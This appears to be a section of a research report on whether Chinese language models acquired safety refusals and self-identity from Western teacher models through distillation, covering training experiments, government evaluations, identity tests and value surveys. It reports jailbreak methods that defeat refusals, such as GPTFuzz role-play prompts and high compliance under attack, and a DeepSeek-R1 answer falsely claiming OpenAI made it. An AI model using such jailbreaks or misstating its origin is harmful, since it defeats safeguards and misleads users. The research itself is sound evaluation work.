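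Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used three pairs of instruct models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with the larger model in each pair as the teacher. They trained the students on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Distilled students learned equally from the reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities, while control students learned from the reference answers alone.

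The researchers also varied the format of the training text. Some students trained on plain text, and others on text in a chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's. All students then received harmful requests in chat format. The table gives the percentage that succeeded in getting a harmful answer on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench:

| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Control without teacher, chat template |
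|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

With the chat template, four of the six results are within about two points of the control's. In those cases, the harmless training itself weakened the refusals, and the teacher made little difference. But on HarmBench, the Llama and Gemma students got worse with a teacher than without one. The control is also closer to distilling a closed model, since it involves only text.

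Budathoki and colleagues also examined the students' internal activations. They found that training with the chat template made the students worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, while training on plain text largely preserved this ability. In the formula above, this loss is a fall in *h* for harmful requests, so refusals can weaken this way as well as through a greater readiness to answer.

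They attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their results fit this explanation poorly. The Llama student's HarmBench rate was 39.8% when both student and teacher used the chat template and 29.8% when neither did, but only 13.4% when just the student used it and 11.4% when just the teacher did. The rate rose sharply only when the formats matched, perhaps because a mismatch made it harder for the student to learn anything from the teacher. Companies that train chatbots normally use a chat template, so the milder plain-text results are a less realistic guide to their models.

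### Reasoning models made by different routes

In *O1 Replication Journey*, a Qwen model became less safe on one test after training on mathematical solutions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar changes in a wider range of reasoning models. It compared models made by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation with ordinary instruct models of the same size and family. The distilled models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model.

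On a set of harmful requests, the instruct models gave safe responses 80% of the time and the distilled models 20%. DeepSeek had built the distilled models from base models, two of them specialized in mathematics, that never had the instruct models' safety training. The gap therefore shows that training on a large amount of R1's text did not give the distilled models comparable refusals, not that distillation removed refusals they already had.

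Other kinds of restraint survived distillation better. The average toxicity score under neutral instructions was 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for the instruct models, compared with 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Training on R1's reasoning can't alone explain the gap between the distilled and fine-tuned models, since both learned from it, though the fine-tuned models saw only about 1,000 examples. The score also moved in opposite directions for different models, falling from 32.6% to 15.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and rising from 8.1% to 19.7% for Llama.

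The distilled models also protected personal data better. After three examples of declining to reveal it, they leaked it in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the instruct models. They appeared to refuse far more harmless moral questions (32% against 0.5%), but that measure is doubtful. One of the fine-tuned models "refused" every such question when given no examples and none when given five, which suggests that Kini and colleagues counted some wrongly formatted answers as refusals.

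### Putting refusals in the data on purpose

A developer who wants refusals can collect them from a teacher. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared several sets of safety data on Qwen3 models and on DeepSeek's distilled models. The set called SafeChain consists of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers. For STAR-1, a larger teacher reasoned about requests with the help of written safety policies, and another model picked the best 1,000 examples. For their own method, Lee and colleagues told the student that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, then trained the student on them without the instruction. The table gives percentages for two of the students:

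| Student and safety data | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 38.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeChain | 43.7 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, own refusals | 9.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 77.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B, none | 52.3 | 54.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
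| R1-Distill-8B, SafeChain | 44.5 | 46.3 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 | 21.3 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B, own refusals | 27.1 | 26.5 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

STAR-1's effect on R1-Distill-8B is good evidence that a model can learn refusals from an outside teacher. Training on its thousand examples cut the model's harmful answers on StrongReject from 54% to 3.5%. Afterward, the model also scored about three points lower on reasoning and refused 12% of harmless requests.

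Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset, made all four Qwen3 models answer more of StrongReject's harmful requests. It made the R1-Distill models safer, but they had been less safe to begin with. This pattern would fit each student moving toward R1's own behavior, though the comparison doesn't include R1's own rate. SafeChain's selection method may also have contributed. SafeChain sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If the teacher answers a prompt safely with probability *a*, the prompt stays in the data with probability *a*⁵, which is 59% for *a* = 0.9 but 3% for *a* = 0.5. This removes most of the prompts where deciding whether to refuse is hard.

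Safety data from another model can weaken a student's reasoning even when the two models are similar in size. When Lee and colleagues swapped safety data between Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, the R1 student's combined rate of harmful answers and mistaken refusals fell by 14.3 points, but Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. Training a student on its own refusals mostly avoids such losses, but the student must already have had some safety training.

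A teacher can also supply the reasoning behind its refusals. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published, the teacher receives a written safety policy with each request, and the developer deletes the policy before training the student on the teacher's reasoning and answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method to six students and seven teachers, all of the teachers being reasoning models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Larger teachers gave safer answers but didn't always produce safer students. The choice of teacher also affected the students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its score after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

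The student models often learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer in a single trial got a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe answers also tended to resemble what the student would have written before safety training. Choosing the least similar of the eight, as judged by internal activations, cut unsafe answers by 28 to 35% on average across three tests, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8 and 11%. The students could thus still behave as they had before safety training, even after further reinforcement learning.

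In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained student models to refuse harmful requests using only 100 harmful prompts. The teacher was a copy of the student with a "refusal direction" added to its activations, the reverse of the change König and colleagues made to their teachers. This copy refused every request, even harmless ones, so the student was trained to match it only on the 50 tokens most closely tied to refusing. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no loss of general ability, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, so a developer couldn't use it with Claude as the teacher.

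None of these teachers was a GPT or Claude model. The experiments show that a model can learn to refuse from text generated by a different model family, and the mechanism doesn't depend on where the teacher was developed. The MOSS project applied the same idea in 2023 by training on harmlessness conversations generated by OpenAI's models.

### Refusals in released Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI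 Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests that included phishing and malware.

These rates measure how well refusals hold up against someone trying to defeat them. A model can do badly on such a test and still refuse when a user asks directly. In *Security Stress Test*, a later test by the research group FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but its safeguards failed in 98 to 100% of cases under attack. V4-Pro had clearly learned to refuse, either from a teacher model or from DeepSeek's own safety training.

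GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, refuses requests more often on some subjects than on others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It never refused in ten tasks that required it to work step by step toward exploiting a software flaw.

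Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. It gives no refusal rate. The testers switched off the closed American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards.

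In the GLM-5.2 tests, by contrast, the American models had their filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and warned that Zhipu's own service might give different results. Running the weights locally rules out the possibility that requests were forwarded to Claude, but it also leaves out any filters that Zhipu runs. The results therefore partly compare American models with filters to a Chinese model without them. TechRepublic reports that CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models locally in 2025.

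Chinese evaluators have found weaknesses too. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It placed nine at medium risk and four in its two lower-risk categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

### Why a model might refuse too little

Anthropic would explain weak safeguards as selective copying, in which the developer collects examples of a teacher model's skills but few of its refusals. GLM-5.2 fits this explanation well. It could have learned to refuse malicious questions from ordinary conversations, while examples of programming work contained no refusals. But CAISI offers the simpler explanation that the exploit tasks lacked the openly malicious wording that triggers the model's refusals. A model trained without any of Claude's text might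 behave the same way.

Later training may also explain weak refusals. A developer might successfully copy a teacher's refusals and then weaken them with months of training on mathematics and code, as the harmless data did in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment. The released model would look the same as one that had never learned the refusals. An outsider would need versions of the model from before and after that training to tell the difference, and companies rarely publish them.

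The developer may also have decided not to spend more on safety. Refusing too much annoys customers, and making refusals hold up under attack takes a lot of testing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu train their models to decline political questions, so they could also train stronger safety refusals, whatever the teacher model's outputs contained. Their models' weak safety refusals are therefore partly a result of the companies' priorities.

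Strong refusals are just as hard to trace. The developer may have written them, generated them with its own model or taken them from an American one. Their wording sometimes suggests their source, as with the Claude-like refusals of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. CAISI measures only whether a model complies, so its results can't show whether the model learned its refusals from a Western model.

Refusals transfer when the developer collects a teacher's responses to dangerous requests, keeps the refusals in the data and doesn't train them away afterward. As few as 1,000 examples can be enough, though the student may still be easy to jailbreak and may refuse some harmless requests. Millions of coding exchanges are unlikely to transfer refusals and may weaken those the student already had. Anthropic's prediction is reasonable for a campaign like MiniMax's, which targeted only programming and tool use, but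 too broad for distillation in general. A developer whose model has already had some safety training may not need an American teacher to strengthen its refusals, since Lee and colleagues got some of their best results from refusals generated by the student itself.

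## What identity and similarity tests find in Chinese models

Researchers test finished Chinese models for more specific traces of Western teacher models than refusal rates, which don't show where a model learned to refuse. They ask a model who made it, since one trained on ChatGPT's answers may say it is ChatGPT. They also measure how closely its answers resemble those of a suspected teacher. These tests have found clear signs of GPT and Claude text in several Chinese models, but they are much worse at showing whether a developer collected that text on purpose or picked it up from ordinary web pages.

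### Chatbots that gave another company's name

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists several early incidents. In one, Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, named OpenAI as its developer in a reply to a user. When asked about its programming interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. People suspected that iFlytek was selling ChatGPT under a new name. iFlytek denied this and said that models trained on the same common datasets, some of which contain OpenAI links, tend to give similar answers.

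Seed, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, identified itself as GPT, and in this case the company admitted using OpenAI's technology. In December 2023 an American technology site, citing internal sources, reported that ByteDance had secretly used the technology to develop its own model. ByteDance replied that a few engineers had used OpenAI's service in an experimental model that it never meant to release, and that they had stopped in April, according to Jiang in *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*. OpenAI called ByteDance's use minimal but suspended its account while it investigated.

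According to The Decoder, a ByteDance spokeswoman also said that GPT-generated data had helped annotate the model early in the Seed project and that the company had since removed that data. Fortune (2024) gives the same explanation for Doubao, ByteDance's public chatbot. Annotation usually means labeling data, and labels alone wouldn't teach a model to call itself GPT. Either Seed also trained on some text written by GPT, or it learned the name from the web.

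The best-known incident followed the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Neowin reported that the model, when asked what model it was, answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". The AI researcher Lucas Beyer repeated the question, and the model called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. Eight answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the first reply was not a one-off. DeepSeek later told journal referees that its web data contained answers by OpenAI's models, which could explain the replies without distillation.

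Google's models have also misidentified themselves as a Chinese model. When asked in Chinese, Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, the Baidu model known in English as Ernie. Google's chatbot Bard told a user in Chinese that Baidu, not Google, had developed it, and repeated this when the user switched to English. Google had little reason to distill a Baidu model, so its Chinese training data probably contained many pages with Wenxin's statements about its identity. GPT-4 has also identified itself as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a model can even misidentify itself as another model from the same company.

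The GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* describes an undocumented block in Gemini Pro that may be related. The model stopped with an error whenever the prompt or its answer contained "OpenAI", "GPT", "Baidu" or "Ernie", but it could discuss Claude and LLaMA. GDELT, which analyzes news coverage from around the world, could not find out why. Whatever the reason, such a block stops a model from naming OpenAI or Baidu as its maker without changing what it has learned.

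### Pressing a model about its identity

Anecdotes like these depend on what users happened to ask. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested models systematically. Most of the researchers worked at Chinese institutions, including Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their identity test has four steps:

1. The researchers write down the true facts about each model, for example that ByteDance developed Doubao.
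2. They prepare 25 questions, with translations, about the model's developers, partners, technology and location.
3. A program called GPTFuzz puts each question inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario. It keeps the prompts that produce false answers and varies them to find more.
4. GPT-4o mini judges whether each answer contradicts the facts.

The score is the share of attempts that succeed, and Lee and colleagues calculated it in three ways. The loose score counts any contradiction, including a wrong location. The strict score counts an answer only if the model says that it is ChatGPT or Claude, or that OpenAI or Anthropic made it, so a model calling itself Gemini would not count. The hard score leaves out prompts that contained identity-related words, because these might have suggested the false answer.

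| Score | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Strict | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Alibaba's Qwen-Max also had a strict score of 0.25. These models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 96 to 100% of the failures under the strict rule but only 78 to 90% of those under the loose rule. Some of the failures under the loose rule were role-play that the prompt had asked for. For example, one jailbreak told DeepSeek-V3 to reply as two characters, one of them ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT character said that OpenAI had made it.

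GPTFuzz searches for prompts that cause failures, so DeepSeek-V3's strict score of 0.25 should be higher than the rate at which it misidentifies itself in response to ordinary questions. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 under the hard rule is also difficult to interpret. Many prompts may have induced the false answer by mentioning ChatGPT, or so many may have mentioned it that few cases were left to count. Lee and colleagues don't report how many prompts contained such words.

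One of R1's failures is hard to blame on the prompt, which named no real company. The researchers told it a story about a fictional AI called John, then asked whether open-source contributors had helped develop it. In its written reasoning, R1 rejected the fictional role and planned to explain that it was "an AI created by OpenAI", then made that false claim in its answer.

### Comparing answers with GPT-4o's

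Lee and colleagues' second test compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts, without asking about identity. A judge model rates the similarity of style, logical structure and content from 0 to 2 each, then gives an overall score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). The prompts came from ShareGPT, Numina (a collection of mathematics problems) and ArenaHard (a set of difficult user requests). The researchers also calculated a simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of neighboring words.

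| Model | Developer | Similarity to GPT-4o | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier version | OpenAI | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 4.05 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.74 | 0.189 |
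| Doubao-Pro | ByteDance | 3.72 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.63 | 0.213 |

Phi-4 is a useful reference point because Microsoft openly trained it on GPT outputs. As expected, its similarity score is well above those of Llama, Doubao and Claude. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 score slightly higher than Phi-4, so they plausibly also trained on a lot of GPT text. The word-pair measure supports this for Qwen-Max but not for DeepSeek-V3, which scores about the same as Doubao and Llama. On that measure, Phi-4 is also closer to GPT-4o than an earlier version of GPT-4o is.

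The ranking also depends on the subject. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao both scored 4.13 and Claude scored 4.11, so DeepSeek-V3's greater resemblance to GPT-4o came from the other prompts. We can't tell from the detailed results which ones, because Lee and colleagues printed the same figures for ArenaHard and ShareGPT. Those figures don't average out to the main results, so one set must be a copying error.

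To check that the similarity score responds to distillation, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data from the evaluation. Its similarity score on ArenaHard rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This suggests that training on a teacher's answers raises the score, at least when the student has trained on the test material. But a model can also score highly for other reasons, such as giving the same correct answer in the same conventional layout.

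The results for reasoning models are the best reason to distrust the score. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on R1's output and said so publicly. Lee and colleagues compared these models with R1 on the mathematics problems and found scores between 3.24 and 3.78. Claude scored higher against GPT-4o, at 4.11, although nobody trained Claude to imitate GPT-4o. R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's own later o1, which scored 4.50.

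R1's score can't settle whether DeepSeek distilled o1, because the same test gives such low scores to the students DeepSeek acknowledges distilling from R1. Larger students scored higher for similarity to R1 than smaller ones, with 3.78 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 3.24 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that larger models learn more of the teacher's patterns. The same difference would appear if the score partly measured ability, because two strong models solve more problems correctly and so agree more often.

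### Claude's refusals in Qwen-Max

In the identity test, Qwen-Max had a strict failure rate of 0.25. Claude was involved in 32% of those failures, or about 8% of all attempts. When Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models failed, they mostly named GPT.

Qwen-Max consistently refused to play the character in the jailbreak, then introduced itself as Claude, "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the same kind of attack in very similar words. Lee and colleagues infer from this that Qwen-Max has "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms".

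The answers are good evidence that Qwen-Max was trained on refusals written by Claude. A model whose training data mentioned Claude only in news articles might give Claude's name by mistake, but it would be unlikely to combine Claude's refusal, name and motto in Claude's usual order. This is one of the clearest cases of alignment transfer from an American model to a commercial Chinese one.

The claim about "mechanisms" goes further than the evidence. Qwen-Max could have learned these answers without Anthropic's written principles or preference training. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether Qwen-Max declines dangerous requests as often as Claude does. All their questions were about identity, and the refusals they found were refusals to play a role. Alibaba may have used its own examples to teach Qwen-Max what to refuse and taken only some of the wording from Claude's text.

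How the refusals reached Alibaba is also uncertain. Qwen-Max names Claude more often than the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released at about the same time. This suggests that the refusals came from a source particular to Qwen-Max, such as a fine-tuning dataset that contained Claude's answers. Conversations with Claude that people posted online would probably have affected the Qwen2.5 models as much. Alibaba has not published Qwen-Max's training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

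### Names learned from the web

Lee and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models gives the strongest support to the contamination explanation. These are the strict scores:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

They conclude that base models show more distillation than instruct models. This can't be right if distillation means training on another model's text, because an instruct model has trained on everything its base model trained on. A better explanation for the result is that fine-tuning teaches a model its name. When asked who developed it, a base model without that training continues the text in the way most common in its training data. By 2024 the web contained many pages on which ChatGPT said that OpenAI had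 developed it.

The American Llama models show that this problem isn't specific to China. Meta's 70-billion-parameter base model had the highest score in the comparison, failing in 29% of attempts, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V3. The fine-tuned Llama models also named OpenAI or Anthropic far more often than the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models did. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have got its score without DeepSeek secretly querying ChatGPT.

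DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, however, had already been fine-tuned, and their scores are still typical of base models. Either their developers put little effort into teaching them their names, which would mean only that the companies were careless, or the fine-tuning data contained the wrong names. Wrong names in that data would point to distillation, because developers choose fine-tuning data more deliberately than web text. Base models' scores don't rule out distillation either, since a developer can add text written by a teacher model to the pretraining data.

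The strength of a false name as evidence can be written as a ratio:

odds of distillation afterward = odds beforehand × *P*(false name | distilled) / *P*(false name | web text only)

If, hypothetically, half of all distilled models and a quarter of other models gave a false name under pressure, a false name would double the odds that a model was distilled. Someone who had thought distillation 50% likely would now put it at two in three. A false name would be much stronger evidence if models trained only on web text hardly ever gave one, but the Llama results suggest that they often do unless their developers train them not to.

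### Whether "hallucination" explains the false names

Li and colleagues ran a broader survey and reached a different conclusion. They tested 27 models, most of them Chinese, with 77 questions about identity. They often asked the questions in a language other than that of the model's home country, because some developers had apparently trained their models to answer only the usual wording correctly. They reported identity confusion in seven models (25.93%), but their counts are inconsistent, so the result is only precise to about a quarter. The text lists two closed models among the seven, a table lists three, and another passage gives the total number of confused models as six.

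Spark now passed every question about its identity by replying with the same paragraph, which introduced it as iFlytek's model. A developer can evidently correct a false name quickly, but the correction doesn't show what happened to anything else the model might have learned from OpenAI's text.

To find the cause of the confusion, Li and colleagues compared the confused models with the ones they claimed to be. They had the models answer the same questions and counted how often each part of speech occurred in the answers. If *p* and *q* are the resulting lists of frequencies for two models, the distance between the models is

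*d*(*p*, *q*) = √ Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

Two sizes of OpenAI's old GPT-2 were close together, at 0.9. Models from different companies were generally further apart. A few pairs, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B (from the Chinese company 01.AI), looked similar at first but differed when the researchers repeated the test on other subsets of the questions. The models that gave false names also differed clearly from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that these were separate models and that the false names were hallucinations, or false statements that a model makes up.

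The first part of this conclusion is reasonable. If iFlytek had passed its users' questions to ChatGPT, the two chatbots' answers should have had nearly the same distribution. Different outputs are evidence against that kind of reuse, and against one company relabeling another's model.

Low similarity between two models' answers is not evidence against one having been trained on the other's text. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on ChatGPT conversations, but it had a different base model, far fewer parameters and much less training than ChatGPT, so its answers would differ in many ways. Similarly, if a company mixed a small share of GPT's answers with text from other sources, its model could pick up GPT's name and some of its refusals while most of its output stayed different.

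Counting parts of speech is also a poor way to look for these traces. "OpenAI developed me" and "Alibaba developed me" have the same grammar, so swapping the names leaves the distance at zero. A refusal copied word for word would change the counts only slightly if it appeared in one of hundreds of answers.

A model that makes up an answer about its maker still draws on its training data, so calling the false names hallucinations does not explain how that data made OpenAI's name such a likely answer. Li and colleagues also assumed from the start that developers act in good faith. Their example of bad faith was using another provider's model and falsely claiming it as one's own, so their study was not designed to detect covert use of an American model.

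Lee and colleagues tried to check whether models give false names because of a general tendency to make things up. Some models had invented an AI called PersonGPT during the jailbreaks, so the researchers asked every model who had developed it. Llama, Gemini and GPT made up an answer. The others did not, including the Chinese models that most often misidentified themselves. One question is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that these models were more likely to make things up.

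### The results in 2026

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 newer models with 12 prompts that ask about identity indirectly. One asks what a museum panel 50 years from now would say about the model's maker. Another puts the question as a logical formula, and a third asks for a poem about the model followed by an account of its creator. Three prompts use images, so text-only models received the other nine. Each prompt started ten separate conversations. If the model avoided the question, a Gemini model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last.

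A second Gemini model then judged the conversation. The strict rate is the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity. A lenient rate adds guesses, hints and role-play. Averaging the results for each prompt gives these strict rates:

| Model | Developer | Direct false claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 74 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 72 |
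| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 66 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 57 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 37 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | ByteDance | 34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 14 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0 |

The table leaves out MiniMax-M2.7 because the detailed figures Krishna and Jain print for it appear to be Gemma's. MiniMax-M2.5's lenient rate was 96%. The confused models most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer.

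Every Chinese model in the table did worse than every Western one. Web contamination alone doesn't easily explain this split, because Western developers train on many of the same web pages. Heavy use of Claude and GPT text in China would help explain it, as would better identity training in the West. The Llama models show how much such training can achieve. In Lee and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter base model named OpenAI or Anthropic in 29% of attempts, while its instruct version did so in 8%.

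The large differences between successive models also suggest that identity training matters a great deal. Alibaba's rate fell from 74% with Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% with Qwen3.6-Plus, and Moonshot's fell from 61% with Kimi-K2.5 to 11% with Kimi-K2.6. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused the drops but could not confirm it. Anthropic says that text from Claude helped train both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. If that is right, Alibaba largely stopped its models from giving false names while still training them on Claude's answers.

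ByteDance's results moved in the opposite direction. Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers in Lee and colleagues' test, but Seed-2.0-Lite made a direct false claim in a third of its conversations in Krishna and Jain's test. The two tests use different prompts, so the increase doesn't show that ByteDance began to use more Western text.

Krishna and Jain call their evidence correlational. Nobody checked all of the Gemini judge's verdicts, and in a sample the researchers reviewed, the judge was inconsistent about which false claims were direct. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and did not run the weights themselves. A Kimi answer that named Anthropic could therefore have come from Claude and been relayed by Moonshot, although this is unlikely to explain results across so many companies.

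### Why a roundabout question gets a different answer

An invented example shows how a model can give its own name when asked directly and still call itself ChatGPT in other situations. A developer has 90,000 ChatGPT conversations to train on, and 1,800 of them (2%) contain the name ChatGPT. A filter removes 95% of those, leaving 90. In 10 of these, a user asks ChatGPT what it is. In the other 80, the name comes up in passing, for example when ChatGPT declines to play a character. The developer then adds 520 examples with the new model's name, of which 500 answer direct questions such as "Who are you?" and 20 cover other situations.

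If the student reproduced the frequencies for each kind of situation separately, it would give the right name with these probabilities:

direct question: 500 / (500 + 10) = 98%

other situations: 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%

Real models apply some of what they learn in one situation to others, so the 500 direct examples would also help with indirect questions. The contrast would be smaller than in this calculation, but in the same direction. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* describes a real case, in which DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT when answering an indirect question, then correctly said it was DeepSeek-V3 when the reporter asked directly.

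Jailbreaks can also lead a model to call itself Claude because a request to play a lawless AI is likely to trigger a refusal, while "Who are you?" gives the model nothing to refuse. If the model learned that refusal from Claude's text, where the next sentence was most often Claude's introduction, it may repeat the introduction too.

The results for individual prompts suggest that directness is only part of the explanation. In the most direct of Krishna and Jain's prompts, a user who has forgotten which AI service he subscribed to asks the model what it is. Qwen3.5-Plus made a false claim in one of ten conversations with this prompt, and in all ten with the logic formula and the poem. But Seed-2.0-Lite and MiMo-V2.5 made false claims to the forgetful user every time and never did so on the museum question. The forgetful user's question followed an instruction to act as an expert coding assistant,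 and perhaps ByteDance and Xiaomi had not included that situation in their identity training. A model's answer seems to depend on whether its developer's own training examples resemble the situation in the test.

In the invented example, the filter also left 88,200 conversations that had never contained ChatGPT's name, which make up 99.9% of the remaining data. The student learns ChatGPT's phrasing, layout and hedging from them even if it never learns the name. Phi-4 is a real example. When Lee and colleagues pressed it about its identity, it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. The researchers think Microsoft had carefully prepared the data on this subject, but Phi-4's answers to other questions still shared more word pairs with GPT-4o's than the answers of any other company's model did.

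## What value surveys and political questions show

Researchers test whether Chinese models share the priorities of Western ones by giving them questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists give to people. In the largest such comparison, Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. But Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models do.

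### Twenty models and two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave questions from two surveys to ten Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and ten American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements covering care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The second survey was the World Values Survey, an international poll. The study used 19 of its questions, which ask whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

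About 500 people from each country had answered the moral questionnaire, and more than 2,300 from each had answered the World Values Survey. The models took each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, with no persona, and again after an instruction that they were Chinese or American. The researchers averaged each model's ratings and then rescaled every person's and every model's ratings to an average of zero, so that a general habit of giving high or low ratings would not matter. If *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are a person's and a model's rescaled ratings of item *i*, their similarity is

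cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / ( √Σ*uᵢ*² · √Σ*vᵢ*² )

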